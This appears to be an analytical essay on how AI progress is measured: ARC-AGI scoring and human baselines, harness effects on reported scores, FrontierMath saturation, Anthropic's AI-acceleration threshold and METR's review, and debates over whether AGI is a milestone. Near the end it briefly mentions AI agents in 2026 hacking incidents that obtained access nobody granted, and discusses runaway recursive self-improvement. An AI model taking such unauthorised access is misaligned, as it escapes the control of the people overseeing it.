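An ARC task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The same hidden rule turns the first grid in each pair into the second. The test taker then sees a new first grid and has to produce the second one.

A simple task might have two examples, each showing a grid before and after a change. In the first, the inside of a green square outline on a black background turns yellow. Several rules would fit: fill in squares, fill in every shape, or paint the middle of the grid yellow. The second example has three green outlines scattered around the grid. A rectangle and an irregular loop turn yellow inside, but a loop with a gap in it stays black. This rules out all three guesses, so the rule must be to fill in closed outlines, whatever their shape or position.

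The test grid contains several more outlines, some with gaps. If the test taker colours one cell incorrectly, the whole answer is wrong. Remembering the rule for colouring this grid doesn't help with the next task, which has a different rule.

### ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

Chollet published the first version, now called ARC-AGI-1, in 2019. The winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the private tasks with a program that tried combinations of hand-written operations until one fitted the examples. According to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), developers then scaled up language models more than 10,000-fold by early 2024, but the best score rose only to about 34%. This was strong evidence that the puzzles tested something models were not gaining from size and more text.

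Scores rose quickly once systems began to adapt during the test. In the 2024 competition, the best system reached 55.5%. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded to run the tests, attributes the rise to two methods. Competitors trained their networks further during the test, and OpenAI built reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering.

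ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025 with the same kind of grids as the first version but harder rules, which solvers often had to apply in sequence or together. An average task took people about five minutes, compared with 30 seconds for the first version. ARC Prize (2025) reported that plain language models scored 0%. A month later OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored about 3%, compared with an average of 60% for people (*OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*). By July 2026 Claude Opus 5 had scored 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2 and 97.5% on the first version (The Decoder, *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*).

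ARC Prize suspects that part of this rise comes from practice on similar puzzles. A developer can have a model invent new puzzles in the same format, solve them, check the answers automatically and train on the successful reasoning, millions of times over. With enough practice puzzles, most private ones will resemble something the model has seen, even if none have leaked. *ARC-AGI-3* reports one sign that models had at least seen the format before. Models receive ARC tasks as grids of numbers. While solving one, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours ARC uses, although the prompt had mentioned neither the colours nor ARC. This shows familiarity with ARC and doesn't prove deliberate training, but it weakens the assumption that people and models start with the same relevant knowledge.

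### ARC-AGI-3: games without instructions

The third version, released in March 2026, consists of 135 small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win, so the player has to find out by trying things. Each game has at least six levels, and later levels build on what the player learned in earlier ones.

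ARC Prize keeps 110 of the games private. It made them different from the 25 public ones because it thought the public and private puzzles in earlier versions had been too alike. The designers also avoided letters, familiar symbols and resemblance to existing games. They checked that random play would almost never win a level, except for some of the easy opening levels.

The score counts actions. If a typical successful player needs *h* actions to finish a level and the system needs *a*, then

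level score = (h / a)²

with a cap slightly above 100%. A system that takes twice as many actions as the person gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more, with the fifth level worth five times as much as the first.

Suppose a game has five levels, each with a human baseline of ten actions. A system finishes the first three levels in 10, 20 and 30 actions and then gets stuck. Its level scores are 100%, 25%, 11%, 0 and 0. With weights of 1 to 5, which add up to 15, its score for the game is

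(1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.11) / 15 ≈ 12%

A system that finishes more than half the levels could therefore score 12%. ARC Prize squares the ratio so that systems can't score highly by trying everything, which is reasonable if the aim is to measure efficient learning. But squaring makes the early scores look closer to total failure than a count of completed levels would.

The formula also counts only actions in the game. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) notes that a system can think for any length of time between moves without penalty. A system that had already practised on thousands of similar games would need few actions, so it would score well, even though Chollet's own formula would penalise that experience.

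### What "humans can solve 100%" means

ARC Prize says that people can solve all of the games. It tested members of the public in San Francisco in 90-minute sessions, paying them $115 to $140 plus $5 for each game they finished. About ten people tried each game once, and ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level.

That claim is about the games and doesn't measure how well a typical person plays them. If every player had only a one-in-four chance of finishing a game, at least two out of ten would still finish it 76% of the time. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists the results for the 25 public games, which are easier than the private ones. People finished the game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten players finished one game, but only two of 14 finished another. Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, writes that people reliably score above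 90%, but OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the same public records that the average tester scored 48%.

The earlier versions have a similar gap between individuals and groups. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* cites a study in which 1,729 crowd workers averaged 64% on a set of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, although 99% of the puzzles were solved by at least one of the ten or so workers assigned to them.

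ARC-AGI-3 bases the number of actions that earns 100% only on players who finished the level. At launch, it used the second-best player's count. ARC Prize soon switched to the median among those who finished, because the old rule rewarded lucky guesses. In *momom2's shortform*, momom2 complains that the method guarantees a high human score and calls it close to p-hacking, which means adjusting an analysis until it gives the desired result. That is too harsh, since ARC Prize published the rule and the public games' records. But momom2 is right that 100% describes a typical successful player, and most attempts fell well short of it. As with ImageNet, "human level" could mean two very different scores, here 48% or 100%.

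### From 0.5% to 62.7% in six months

At release, the best AI models scored less than 1%. Even their order depended on the baseline. Under the first rule, Gemini 3.1 Pro led with 0.37% and Claude Opus 4.6 had 0.25%, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. Under the revised rule, Opus led with 0.50% and Gemini had 0.40%. Both models were essentially failing. The later official scores, on private games, rose quickly:

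| Model | Official score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% |

ARC Prize attributed Opus 5's jump in score to better reasoning. The Decoder suggests another possible explanation: Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format became public and could have trained it on similar games. Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, provides some evidence for this, because Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 much less there. Opus 5 worked out one game built from common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in an unusual way. Ning thinks these results are consistent with training on one genre of puzzle, although his test can't show what data Anthropic used.

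*How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026) compares AI agents with people who thought aloud while playing ARC-AGI-3. The agents recognised a game's mechanism before first triggering it in 5.6% to 13.2% of the cases compared, while people did so in 4%. The agents may be better at inferring rules from the opening picture, or the games may resemble ones they trained on.

### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

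ARC Prize published two results for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 in September, 62.7% and 99.9%. They differ because of the *harness*, the software that connects a model to a test. The harness sends the model each new screen as text, passes the model's chosen action to the game, and determines how much of the earlier play the model can still see.

OpenAI had complained in July about the official harness, which it found deleted GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move. The model had to work out the game again each time from a list of past moves and its own brief notes. When the record grew too long, the harness also dropped the oldest part. OpenAI switched on two settings that it uses in its own products. One kept the private reasoning, and the other, called *compaction*, summarised old material instead of deleting it. With both on, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3%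 to 38.3%.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's new score exceeded Opus 5's 30.2%. The comparison is unfair because Opus 5's official score came from the harder private games.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* therefore reports results from two harnesses. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write down. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's own features to keep its private reasoning and summarise long histories. ARC Prize tested both at several settings for how much the model reasons:

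| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra with no reasoning in the Provider Adapter beat Astra with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness by 34 points. Much of what looked like a reasoning limit in the Standard harness was therefore a memory limit. TNW also notes that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from different harnesses. The fair comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

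The 62.7% figure is better for comparing companies' models under equal conditions, while 99.9% is more relevant to whether a system can learn these games as well as a person, because the human testers did not forget their thoughts after every move. Chollet accepts general settings that any paying user can switch on, but rejects harnesses that were built for the benchmark or contain knowledge of it. *ARC-AGI-3* gives an example of why. With a harness that Duke University researchers had designed around a few public games, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on one game but stayed at 0% on another.

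The same distinction applies to a claim by the software maker Strands Agents. *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Opus 5, which has an official score of 30.2%, completed all levels with the company's general-purpose harness. If this result holds on private games, Opus 5 could have learned nearly everything Astra did. If it comes from the public games, it proves little, because ARC Prize has released a program that scores 100% on those by replaying people's moves.

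Single results can also be unreliable. *When the harness decides success* (2026) lists every run in a comparison of several harness configurations. On one game, a run in one configuration scored 100 and a run in another scored 18. An earlier run in the second configuration had scored 58 before it ran out of time, so part of the difference was probably due to chance rather than the harness. This is less of a concern for Astra's Provider Adapter results, which all lie between 96.7% and 99.9%.

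With the Provider Adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, so it had passed human parity by ARC-AGI-3's measure. Even its 62.7% in the Standard harness is higher than OpenAI's 48% estimate for the average tester, although OpenAI has an interest in that estimate and based it on the easier games. People are more efficient by other measures, such as cost. The 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 a game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they tried.

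### Why ARC Prize does not call it AGI

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It calls Astra's result a major milestone but not proof of AGI, and says it made this clear at launch. The ARC games have fixed rules and definite goals, while the real world is open-ended. Someone starting a new job, for example, has to deal with customers who change their minds and goals that nobody has fully specified.

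This seems fair, but ARC Prize had sounded more confident when the scores were low. "As long as that gap remains, we do not have AGI," ARC Prize wrote when it announced ARC-AGI-3. After launch it said of its human results, "We do not yet have AGI. This dataset is the receipt." Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* presented the test as a way to detect AGI's arrival. When a model later scored 99.9%, ARC Prize said it would make a new test. One objection is that a test used this way can show that AGI is absent but not that it has arrived.

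The argument is sound but limited, because being able to learn simple games may be necessary for general intelligence without being sufficient. ARC Prize's definition also covers *any* skill a human can acquire, so no finite set of games could prove that a system meets it, though a single skill the system can't learn would disprove it.

But if failing the test is evidence against AGI, passing it must be evidence for AGI, though possibly much weaker. Suppose a system starts with a 10% chance of being general, as in the earlier example of 1,000 candidate systems, and that a general system would pass 95% of the time and any other system 30% of the time. A failure lowers the chance to less than 1%, which is nearly decisive, while a pass raises it to 26%, which is inconclusive. ARC Prize's private games were meant to make it unlikely that a system without general intelligence would pass, but the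 results from Witness are a reason to doubt that the games achieve this.

The objection is stronger against the series as a whole. ARC Prize describes the remaining gap between AI and people as a moving target that requires new versions as AI improves. Each version can show a weakness that the previous one missed, which is useful to researchers. But unless ARC Prize says which results would be enough, even well-made tests can't settle whether AGI has been achieved.

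In September ARC Prize was considering how its next tests might measure open-ended invention and AI systems' ability to improve themselves. Other researchers are extending the existing puzzles to cover learning over longer periods. *Continual-ARC* (2026) gives a system a long series of tasks, including 25 rules from ARC-AGI-2 with eight new puzzles for each, and then tests it on puzzles it has not seen. This is closer to what a new employee does, and to the memory ability for which GPT-5 scored zero. But on 61 of 100 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, the small model Qwen3.5-9B reached its reply length limit before giving an answer, so its score is weak evidence of whether it could have learned the rules.

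## When a rising measure counts as a goal reached

GPT-6 Astra could score 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 without settling whether it was AGI, partly because ARC Prize had never said which score would be enough. Choosing such a score is hard for any measure that rises continuously, because the choice of metric affects how sudden the rise looks, tests run out of hard items, measurements have errors, and the goal itself may have no exact boundary. An older objection is that a rising score may not lead towards the goal at all.

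### How a metric turns steady progress into a jump

Suppose a problem takes ten steps and a model has to get all of them right. If it gets each step right 80% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, its chance of a correct answer is 0.8^10, or about 11%. The table shows how this chance changes as the model gets better at single steps.

| Single steps right | Ten-step problems right | Hundred-step problems right |
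|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11% | almost 0% |
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% |
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% |

The same model's improvement looks different depending on the length of the answers being scored. Its score on single steps rises by 19 points. On ten-step answers it goes from weak to strong, and on hundred-step answers it shows no visible progress for a long time and then improves suddenly.

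The effect matters because researchers have reported many sudden leaps. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability "emergent" if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. Extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted such an ability, so the researchers asked whether even larger models might gain more abilities in the same way.

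Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these leaps came from the metric. They gave GPT-3 models of different sizes arithmetic problems, such as adding two four-digit numbers. The ability seemed to appear suddenly in the larger models when they counted only fully correct answers, but performance improved steadily with size when they counted how many changes it would take to correct each answer. Larger test sets also showed that the small models' accuracy was very low but not zero. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 language tasks, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two metrics, both of which give no credit for a near miss. The researchers also produced "emergent" abilities in simple image networks by choosing a strict enough metric.

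One reply is that the harsh metric is often the right one. A bank transfer with only nine of an account number's ten digits right doesn't reach the right account, so for the customer the ability does appear late and quickly. This is compatible with Schaeffer and colleagues' result, which concerns whether anything sudden happens inside the models and whether researchers could have predicted it.

Another reply disputes the result itself. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the debate, finds that continuous metrics smooth out some jumps but not all. If researchers train the same model several times from different random starting points, some of the trained models can have the ability and others lack it, with few in between. The average over many such models may rise gradually even though each one either has the ability or lacks it.

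So the shape of a curve, whether a sudden leap or a smooth rise, is poor evidence of whether AI has crossed an important line. Comparisons with people depend less on the choice of metric. If a person gets 95% of steps right and a model gets 96%, the model is ahead on single steps and also on ten-step problems (66% to 60%), so it overtakes the person at the same moment under either metric. Whether a model reaches a fixed pass mark does depend on the metric. A model that gets 90% of single steps right meets a 90% pass mark for steps but gets only about 35% of ten-step answers right.

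### FrontierMath and the top of the scale

Some people would wait until a model gets nearly everything right instead of choosing a pass mark, but results on Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark, FrontierMath, show that this leaves questions open. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* reports that the best overall score was about 10% at the start of 2025 and about 25% later that year. When Epoch launched Tier 4, the hardest part, in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%, or two or three of the 50 problems.

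In June 2026 Epoch published a corrected version of FrontierMath with 43 Tier 4 problems, after finding errors in 42% of all the benchmark's problems. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected Tier 4 set in September, leaving about one problem unsolved. It then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

The corrections can't explain the rise. Even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to get right, a model that scored 5% on the whole set would have solved only about 9% of the valid problems. The models went from failing nearly all of these problems to solving nearly all of them in 14 months.

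When scores are near the maximum, a benchmark does little to distinguish one model from the next. A model that solves all 43 problems in Tier 4 might have a long-run success rate on such problems of 99.99%, or of only 93%, because a model at 93% would still get a perfect score about one time in 20. That is the difference between failing one problem in 10,000 and failing one in 14. Any errors left in the answer key also start to account for most of the lost points, as they did with ImageNet's labels. One wrong official answer among the 43 would lower a perfect mathematician's score by 2.3 percentage points.

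Gains shrink even before a benchmark reaches its maximum score. According to Bengio and colleagues, the best models went from about 5% to 25% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from over 100 fields, and from about 75% to 85% on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions. The gain on GPQA was half as large in points, but only 25 points were left to gain, and the models removed about 40% of their remaining errors.

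The maximum score does not mark the limit of mathematical ability, since it depends on which problems Epoch could collect. The problems also have definite answers that a program can check, so a high score doesn't show whether a model can prove a theorem or choose a question worth asking.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND Corporation report drafted by language models and checked and revised by the researchers, says that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. ARC-AGI-3 took only six months to saturate with OpenAI's own harness. Benchmarks saturate this quickly because people build them from items that current models fail, since a test that models already pass would be useless, and the models then improve through the range that the test can measure. In the formula behind the Epoch index, the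 expected score on a benchmark with a slope of 0.2 rises from 10% to 90% over 22 index points, which takes about 19 months at the recent rate of 14 points a year. Such a benchmark measures progress well for a year or two, but the top of its scale has no special connection with general intelligence.

### Has AI doubled the pace of its own development?

A company can avoid some of these problems by stating a numerical threshold in advance. Anthropic did so in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the rules by which it ties safety measures to what its AI can do. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing for herself, summarises the July 2026 version. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, AI has "dramatically accelerated" progress when two conditions hold:

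1. Anthropic observes or expects overall capabilities to improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI was contributing much to AI research.
2. The cause is plausibly that AI is automating this research, rather than faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains that by the time Anthropic reaches this threshold, it plans to have made its AI harder to steal and to monitor its own AI development. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) Between August and November 2026, Anthropic and METR gave several different answers about whether AI had crossed the threshold, even though it looks precise. Anthropic's wording in the table comes from Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) and Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026).

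| 2026 | Source | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| August | Anthropic's public risk report | Research is significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2" |
| Early November | Anthropic's amended share prospectus | Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 5 November | METR's review of the risk report | It is plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed it |
| 9 November | Anthropic's report on its model Mythos 5.2 | This model has not met it, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
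| 10 November | Anthropic's second amended prospectus | Anthropic has met it, judging by the models it expects |

METR's staff studied Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October. Their main public evidence is a version of the Epoch index that Anthropic calculates for its own models. According to Infobae, scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Overall, METR judged that capabilities on well-specified tasks were improving about twice as fast as before, but that the true figure could be closer to 1.3 or 3 times. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* adds that METR's team had some disagreements about this.

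An interval from 1.5 to 2.8 is strong evidence of acceleration, but it includes values on both sides of 2. The August report shows why it makes little sense to treat 2 as an exact threshold. Brinsa says that Anthropic's private version of the report gave a central estimate just below 2, which the company thought more likely too high than too low, but added that exceeding 2 overall seemed plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". That seems right, because the difference between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with the uncertainty.

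People also disagree about what to measure, so a more precise measurement would not end the disagreement. The policy compares the present rate with the *fastest* sustained earlier rate, while METR's estimate of 1.9 is relative to Anthropic's rate before October 2025. One reason METR gives for why its estimate might be too high is that this earlier growth may have been unusually slow. If the fastest sustained rate was 20% higher than the one METR used, the estimate would fall from 1.9 to about 1.6.

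The result also depends on the choice of models and index. Infobae reports that Anthropic gave a figure of 1.7 when it released Haiku 5.5, and that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, guesses that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agent tasks than Epoch's, whose upper end depends more on mathematics. Lewis's objection to such scales also applies here, because "twice as fast" assumes that an index point always stands for the same amount of improvement, which nobody has shown.

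People also read the rule differently. Zinner describes the threshold as AI-assisted research doubling the pace, which could mean that AI's own contribution has to reach a factor of 2. Cotra says the total pace has to double and AI has to be a plausible cause, and she concluded that Anthropic had probably already crossed the threshold. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the acceleration, and estimates, with a lot of uncertainty, that about 80% of it comes from the use of AI. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, AI accounts for 0.72 of the 0.9 increase, so AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast.

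Several impressive figures measure how much faster individual researchers work, which is a different quantity. Anthropic's staff estimated in informal polls that the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR considered these polls very weak evidence. It had made a similar complaint about a survey in the company's February report, writing that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the survey was small and its questions were too coarse (METR, 2026). Anthropic also says it merges eight times as much code a day as it did from 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), of METR, infers from this that the company's researchers get more than twice as much done, though others at METR disagree.

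Even a correct estimate of this kind wouldn't show that capabilities are improving twice as fast. Cotra explains why with a simple economic model in which better algorithms depend equally on researchers' labour and on computing power for experiments:

rate of improvement in algorithms ∝ √(labour × computing power)

If AI doubles the useful labour and computing power stays the same, algorithms improve only √2, or about 1.4, times as fast. Capabilities speed up by less than that, because they also depend on the computing power used in training. Cotra estimates that to double the pace of overall progress, algorithms would have to improve two to three times as fast, which would take four to nine times as much labour. She raises this to about ten times because new ideas get harder to find. Her result is close to the staff's estimate of 12, but the agreement is weak support for either number, because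 other reasonable assumptions would give quite different results.

Anthropic announced on 10 November that it had met the threshold, one day after reporting that its newest released model had not. Both statements are possible because the policy uses the word "expects". As Zinner notes, the report is about a single model, while the announcement is about where the company expects its research to go. After METR's report, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research but that it was hard to say exactly how much, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

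A rule can allow for measurement error if its makers decide beforehand what to do when the interval includes the threshold. A company could act as soon as 2 lies inside the interval, or wait until the whole interval is above 2. With METR's figures, the first rule would already require action and the second would not. The first rule is the sensible choice when acting late would be much worse than acting early, as with a theft of dangerous AI. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, so their dispute over the threshold was not about whether those models were about to cause a disaster.

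### Grains and heaps

Unlike Anthropic's threshold, "general intelligence" doesn't include a number, and an ancient Greek puzzle suggests that it may not have a precise boundary. Ten thousand grains of sand, piled up, make a heap, and taking one grain from a heap still leaves a heap. But if that is always true, someone could take away 9,999 grains one at a time and the last grain would still be a heap, which is absurd even though each step seems reasonable.

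The same argument applies to Chen and colleagues' definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. Imagine a list of 10,000 such tasks and a system that can do all of them. If it lost the ability to do one, such as solving cryptic crosswords, it could still do "almost all" of them, and the same would be true if it lost one more. Removing tasks one at a time eventually leaves a system that can only add.

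Philosophers disagree about what has gone wrong. On one view, the word "heap" has an exact boundary, perhaps between 217 and 218 grains, but nobody can know where it is. On another, being a heap is a matter of degree, so removing each grain makes "this is a heap" slightly less true. On a third view, *supervaluationism*, there are many places where one could reasonably draw the line. A statement is true if it would be true wherever one reasonably drew the line, false if it would be false in every case, and neither otherwise.

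On all three views there are clear cases. Ten thousand piled-up grains are a heap and one grain is not. Deep Blue, which could only play chess, did not have general intelligence on any reasonable definition. A system that could learn any human job in the usual time and do it as well as the best people would have general intelligence on every reasonable definition. The difference between the two systems would be real even if no single improvement turned one into the other, just as a man of 40 is an adult even though he didn't become one on a particular afternoon. Being unable to say exactly when general intelligence was achieved is therefore a bad reason to conclude that it hasn't been or never will be.

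The supervaluationist's approach is useful in practice because it checks a system against several reasonable boundaries instead of searching for the one true boundary. Aguilera Briones did roughly this for the systems of 2024 and 2025, and the verdicts differed, as one would expect of a borderline case. A separate problem is that the term AGI is also *ambiguous*, meaning that people use it for different things. Sarma and colleagues discuss a large survey of AI researchers in which the median predicted date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. That 69-year gap comes mostly from asking about different things, which clearer questions can address. Sarma and colleagues add that people who share a definition and the same data often still reach very different conclusions, so better definitions would remove only part of the disagreement.

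People can also replace a vague concept with a precise threshold for a particular purpose. Most countries let people vote at 18, although a person's judgement doesn't change overnight. Sarma and colleagues suggest similar thresholds for governments, such as when AI systems can complete software projects of several weeks on their own, or when they substantially automate more than half of AI research. Reaching one of these would give governments reason to revise plans that assume AI will develop slowly, even though it wouldn't prove that the systems had general intelligence.

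### Climbing a tree to reach the moon

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a philosopher who worked on machine translation in the 1950s, doubted that early successes in AI added up to steady progress toward a goal. He thought that people who saw a program do something badly assumed it would soon do it well, when the remaining work could be much greater than the work already done.

Bar-Hillel's best-known example, from 1960, is the sentence "The box was in the pen," from a short story about a boy who has been looking for his toy box and finally finds it. A reader knows that "pen" means a playpen here, because a toy box is bigger than a writing pen. Translation programs of the time lacked this knowledge. Bar-Hillel argued that a program would need something like a whole encyclopaedia to translate such sentences reliably, and he thought giving it one was hopeless.

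Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and lifelong critic of AI, made this "first-step fallacy" a general objection to the field. He quoted his brother Stuart, who compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. The monkey's progress is real, and a chart of its height above the ground would rise steadily, but the chart would not show that the tree has a top.

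The objection shows that a rising score need not lead to the goal, but not that any particular score fails to. To show that, a critic has to identify what the methods behind the score can't do, and Bar-Hillel deserves credit for doing so. Today's translation systems routinely handle sentences like his, but developers got there by training neural networks on enormous amounts of text rather than by extending the dictionaries and grammar rules of the 1950s. Bar-Hillel was therefore right about the limits of the methods of his time, though he was wrong to think the goal was out of reach. Something similar happened on a smaller scale with ARC-AGI-1, where scores rose quickly only after developers changed their methods. Such cases suggest that it is safer to extrapolate the progress of the whole field, which can change methods, than that of any single method.

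The best answer to Dreyfus is a newer one, that language models now help researchers look for better ways to build AI, while a monkey in a tree can't help design a rocket. If METR is right that most of Anthropic's acceleration is due to AI, even a method that can't reach general intelligence by itself could speed up the discovery of one that can. METR also saw no sign of a serious bottleneck in the next 12 months, though it changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times and says it is not confident.

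This answer is strong but not conclusive, because the evidence of acceleration comes from the same kind of measure that is in question. METR found the acceleration on well-specified tasks and is less sure about others. McCandlish also describes METR as concluding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training models on its own. If AI lacks the judgement to recognise a promising new direction, it could still make researchers much faster at following the directions they already have.

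### "AGI is not a milestone"

In *AGI is not a milestone* (AI Snake Oil, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that people should stop treating AGI as a goal to reach. Companies talk about AGI the way the Manhattan Project's scientists talked about the atomic bomb. The bomb was a proper milestone because nobody who saw it explode could doubt that it worked, and because it changed the world almost at once. Narayanan and Kapoor think AGI has neither feature, and that if a company announced it had built AGI, by whatever definition, nothing would follow for businesses, governments or safety.

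They give three reasons. First, industries need many further inventions and a lot of time before a capable system changes how they work, and they change only as fast as people and institutions do. Second, capability is different from power, so an increase in capability doesn't mark a moment when people lose control. Third, people care about AGI because of its effects but define it by the system's properties, and the effects depend heavily on how people use it. We can therefore judge only afterwards whether a system was transformative.

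The argument about effects is hard to fault when applied to the word "AGI". A hospital deciding whether to let a model read scans needs to know how often the model misses a tumour, and that rate is the same whether or not its maker calls it AGI. The essay also explains why people could argue about whether AGI had arrived in 2026 when no one could point to anything like an explosion.

The claim that AI's impact has to wait for slow institutions looks weaker than it did in May 2025. In AI research, the makers of a new system are also its first users. They need no regulator's approval or sales campaign, and according to The Indian Express, Anthropic's staff were already working with unreleased internal models. AI could have large effects on AI research long before it has large effects on hospitals. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that even if research sped up, its results would still have to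 spread through the economy at the usual pace.

Their distinction between capability and power has a similar gap, because it works only as long as people decide what a system may do. A system that is good at breaking into computers can obtain access that nobody gave it, and The Indian Express refers to several high-profile hacking incidents involving AI agents in 2026. Such incidents show that a capability can give a system some power, though not that people are about to lose control.

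A judgement can be useful even if it is made in retrospect. Economists usually date the start of a recession months after it has begun, but the recession still matters to people who lose their jobs in the meantime. Governments deal with the delay by watching early signs, such as claims for unemployment benefit, and the triggers that Sarma and colleagues propose would serve the same purpose.

The most serious objection is that a quantity can change smoothly and still have a point beyond which everything goes differently. In an epidemic, each infected person passes the disease to some average number of others. If that number is 0.9, the outbreak dies out, and if it is 1.1, it grows until something else stops it. AI research might have a similar number. Suppose every improvement in AI speeds up research enough to produce a further improvement *k* times as large. The total gain from one initial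 improvement is then

1 + k + k² + k³ + …

If k is 0.5, the total is twice the first improvement, and if k is 0.9, it is ten times. If k is 1 or more, the sum has no limit, and progress continues until something outside the formula, such as a shortage of chips, slows it down. Cotra thinks something like this is possible, and says that a naive extrapolation of the current acceleration would lead to superintelligence within a year. The extrapolation is naive because it assumes that the speed-up will keep compounding and that diminishing returns won't overtake it.

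Such a point would be a milestone in the sense that matters most, but not a good definition of AGI, because k depends only on AI research. It could pass 1 with systems that can't drive a car, or stay below 1 with systems that can do most office jobs. The change would also be much less noticeable than an atomic explosion. With k at 0.98, the tenth further improvement is about 18% smaller than the first, and with k at 1.02 it is about 22% larger. METR needed 11 weeks of access to a company's private data to obtain its interval of 1.5 to 2.8, which is far too wide to distinguish those two cases.

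## Changing standards, and who declares the goal reached

People who think machines already have human-level intelligence often complain that sceptics raise the standard whenever a machine meets it. In Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, a friend of the writer says that most people in 1995 would have called today's systems humanlike, or even superhuman. The historian Pamela McCorduck described this pattern, now called the *AI effect*, in her book *Machines Who Think*. Once a program can do something, people stop seeing that ability as a sign of intelligence, so AI researchers don't get credit for the problems they have solved.

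People do tend to stop treating a task as a sign of general intelligence once a machine succeeds at it, for two possible reasons. Sceptics may be denying machines credit, perhaps because they want to keep something special for people. Or the machine's success may have shown that the task never required general intelligence, in which case people were right to change the standard.

### Chess and the Turing test

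Many people once expected that a machine would need much of human intelligence to play chess well. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence, and might get bored with chess and prefer to talk about poetry. Deep Blue, which could only play chess, beat Kasparov in 1997 by examining about 200 million positions a second.

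Scientific American cites Hofstadter for the claim that people dismiss a skill as mechanical once a machine has it. But his own prediction about chess supports the other explanation. He had described in advance what a winning machine would be like, and Deep Blue was nothing like his description.

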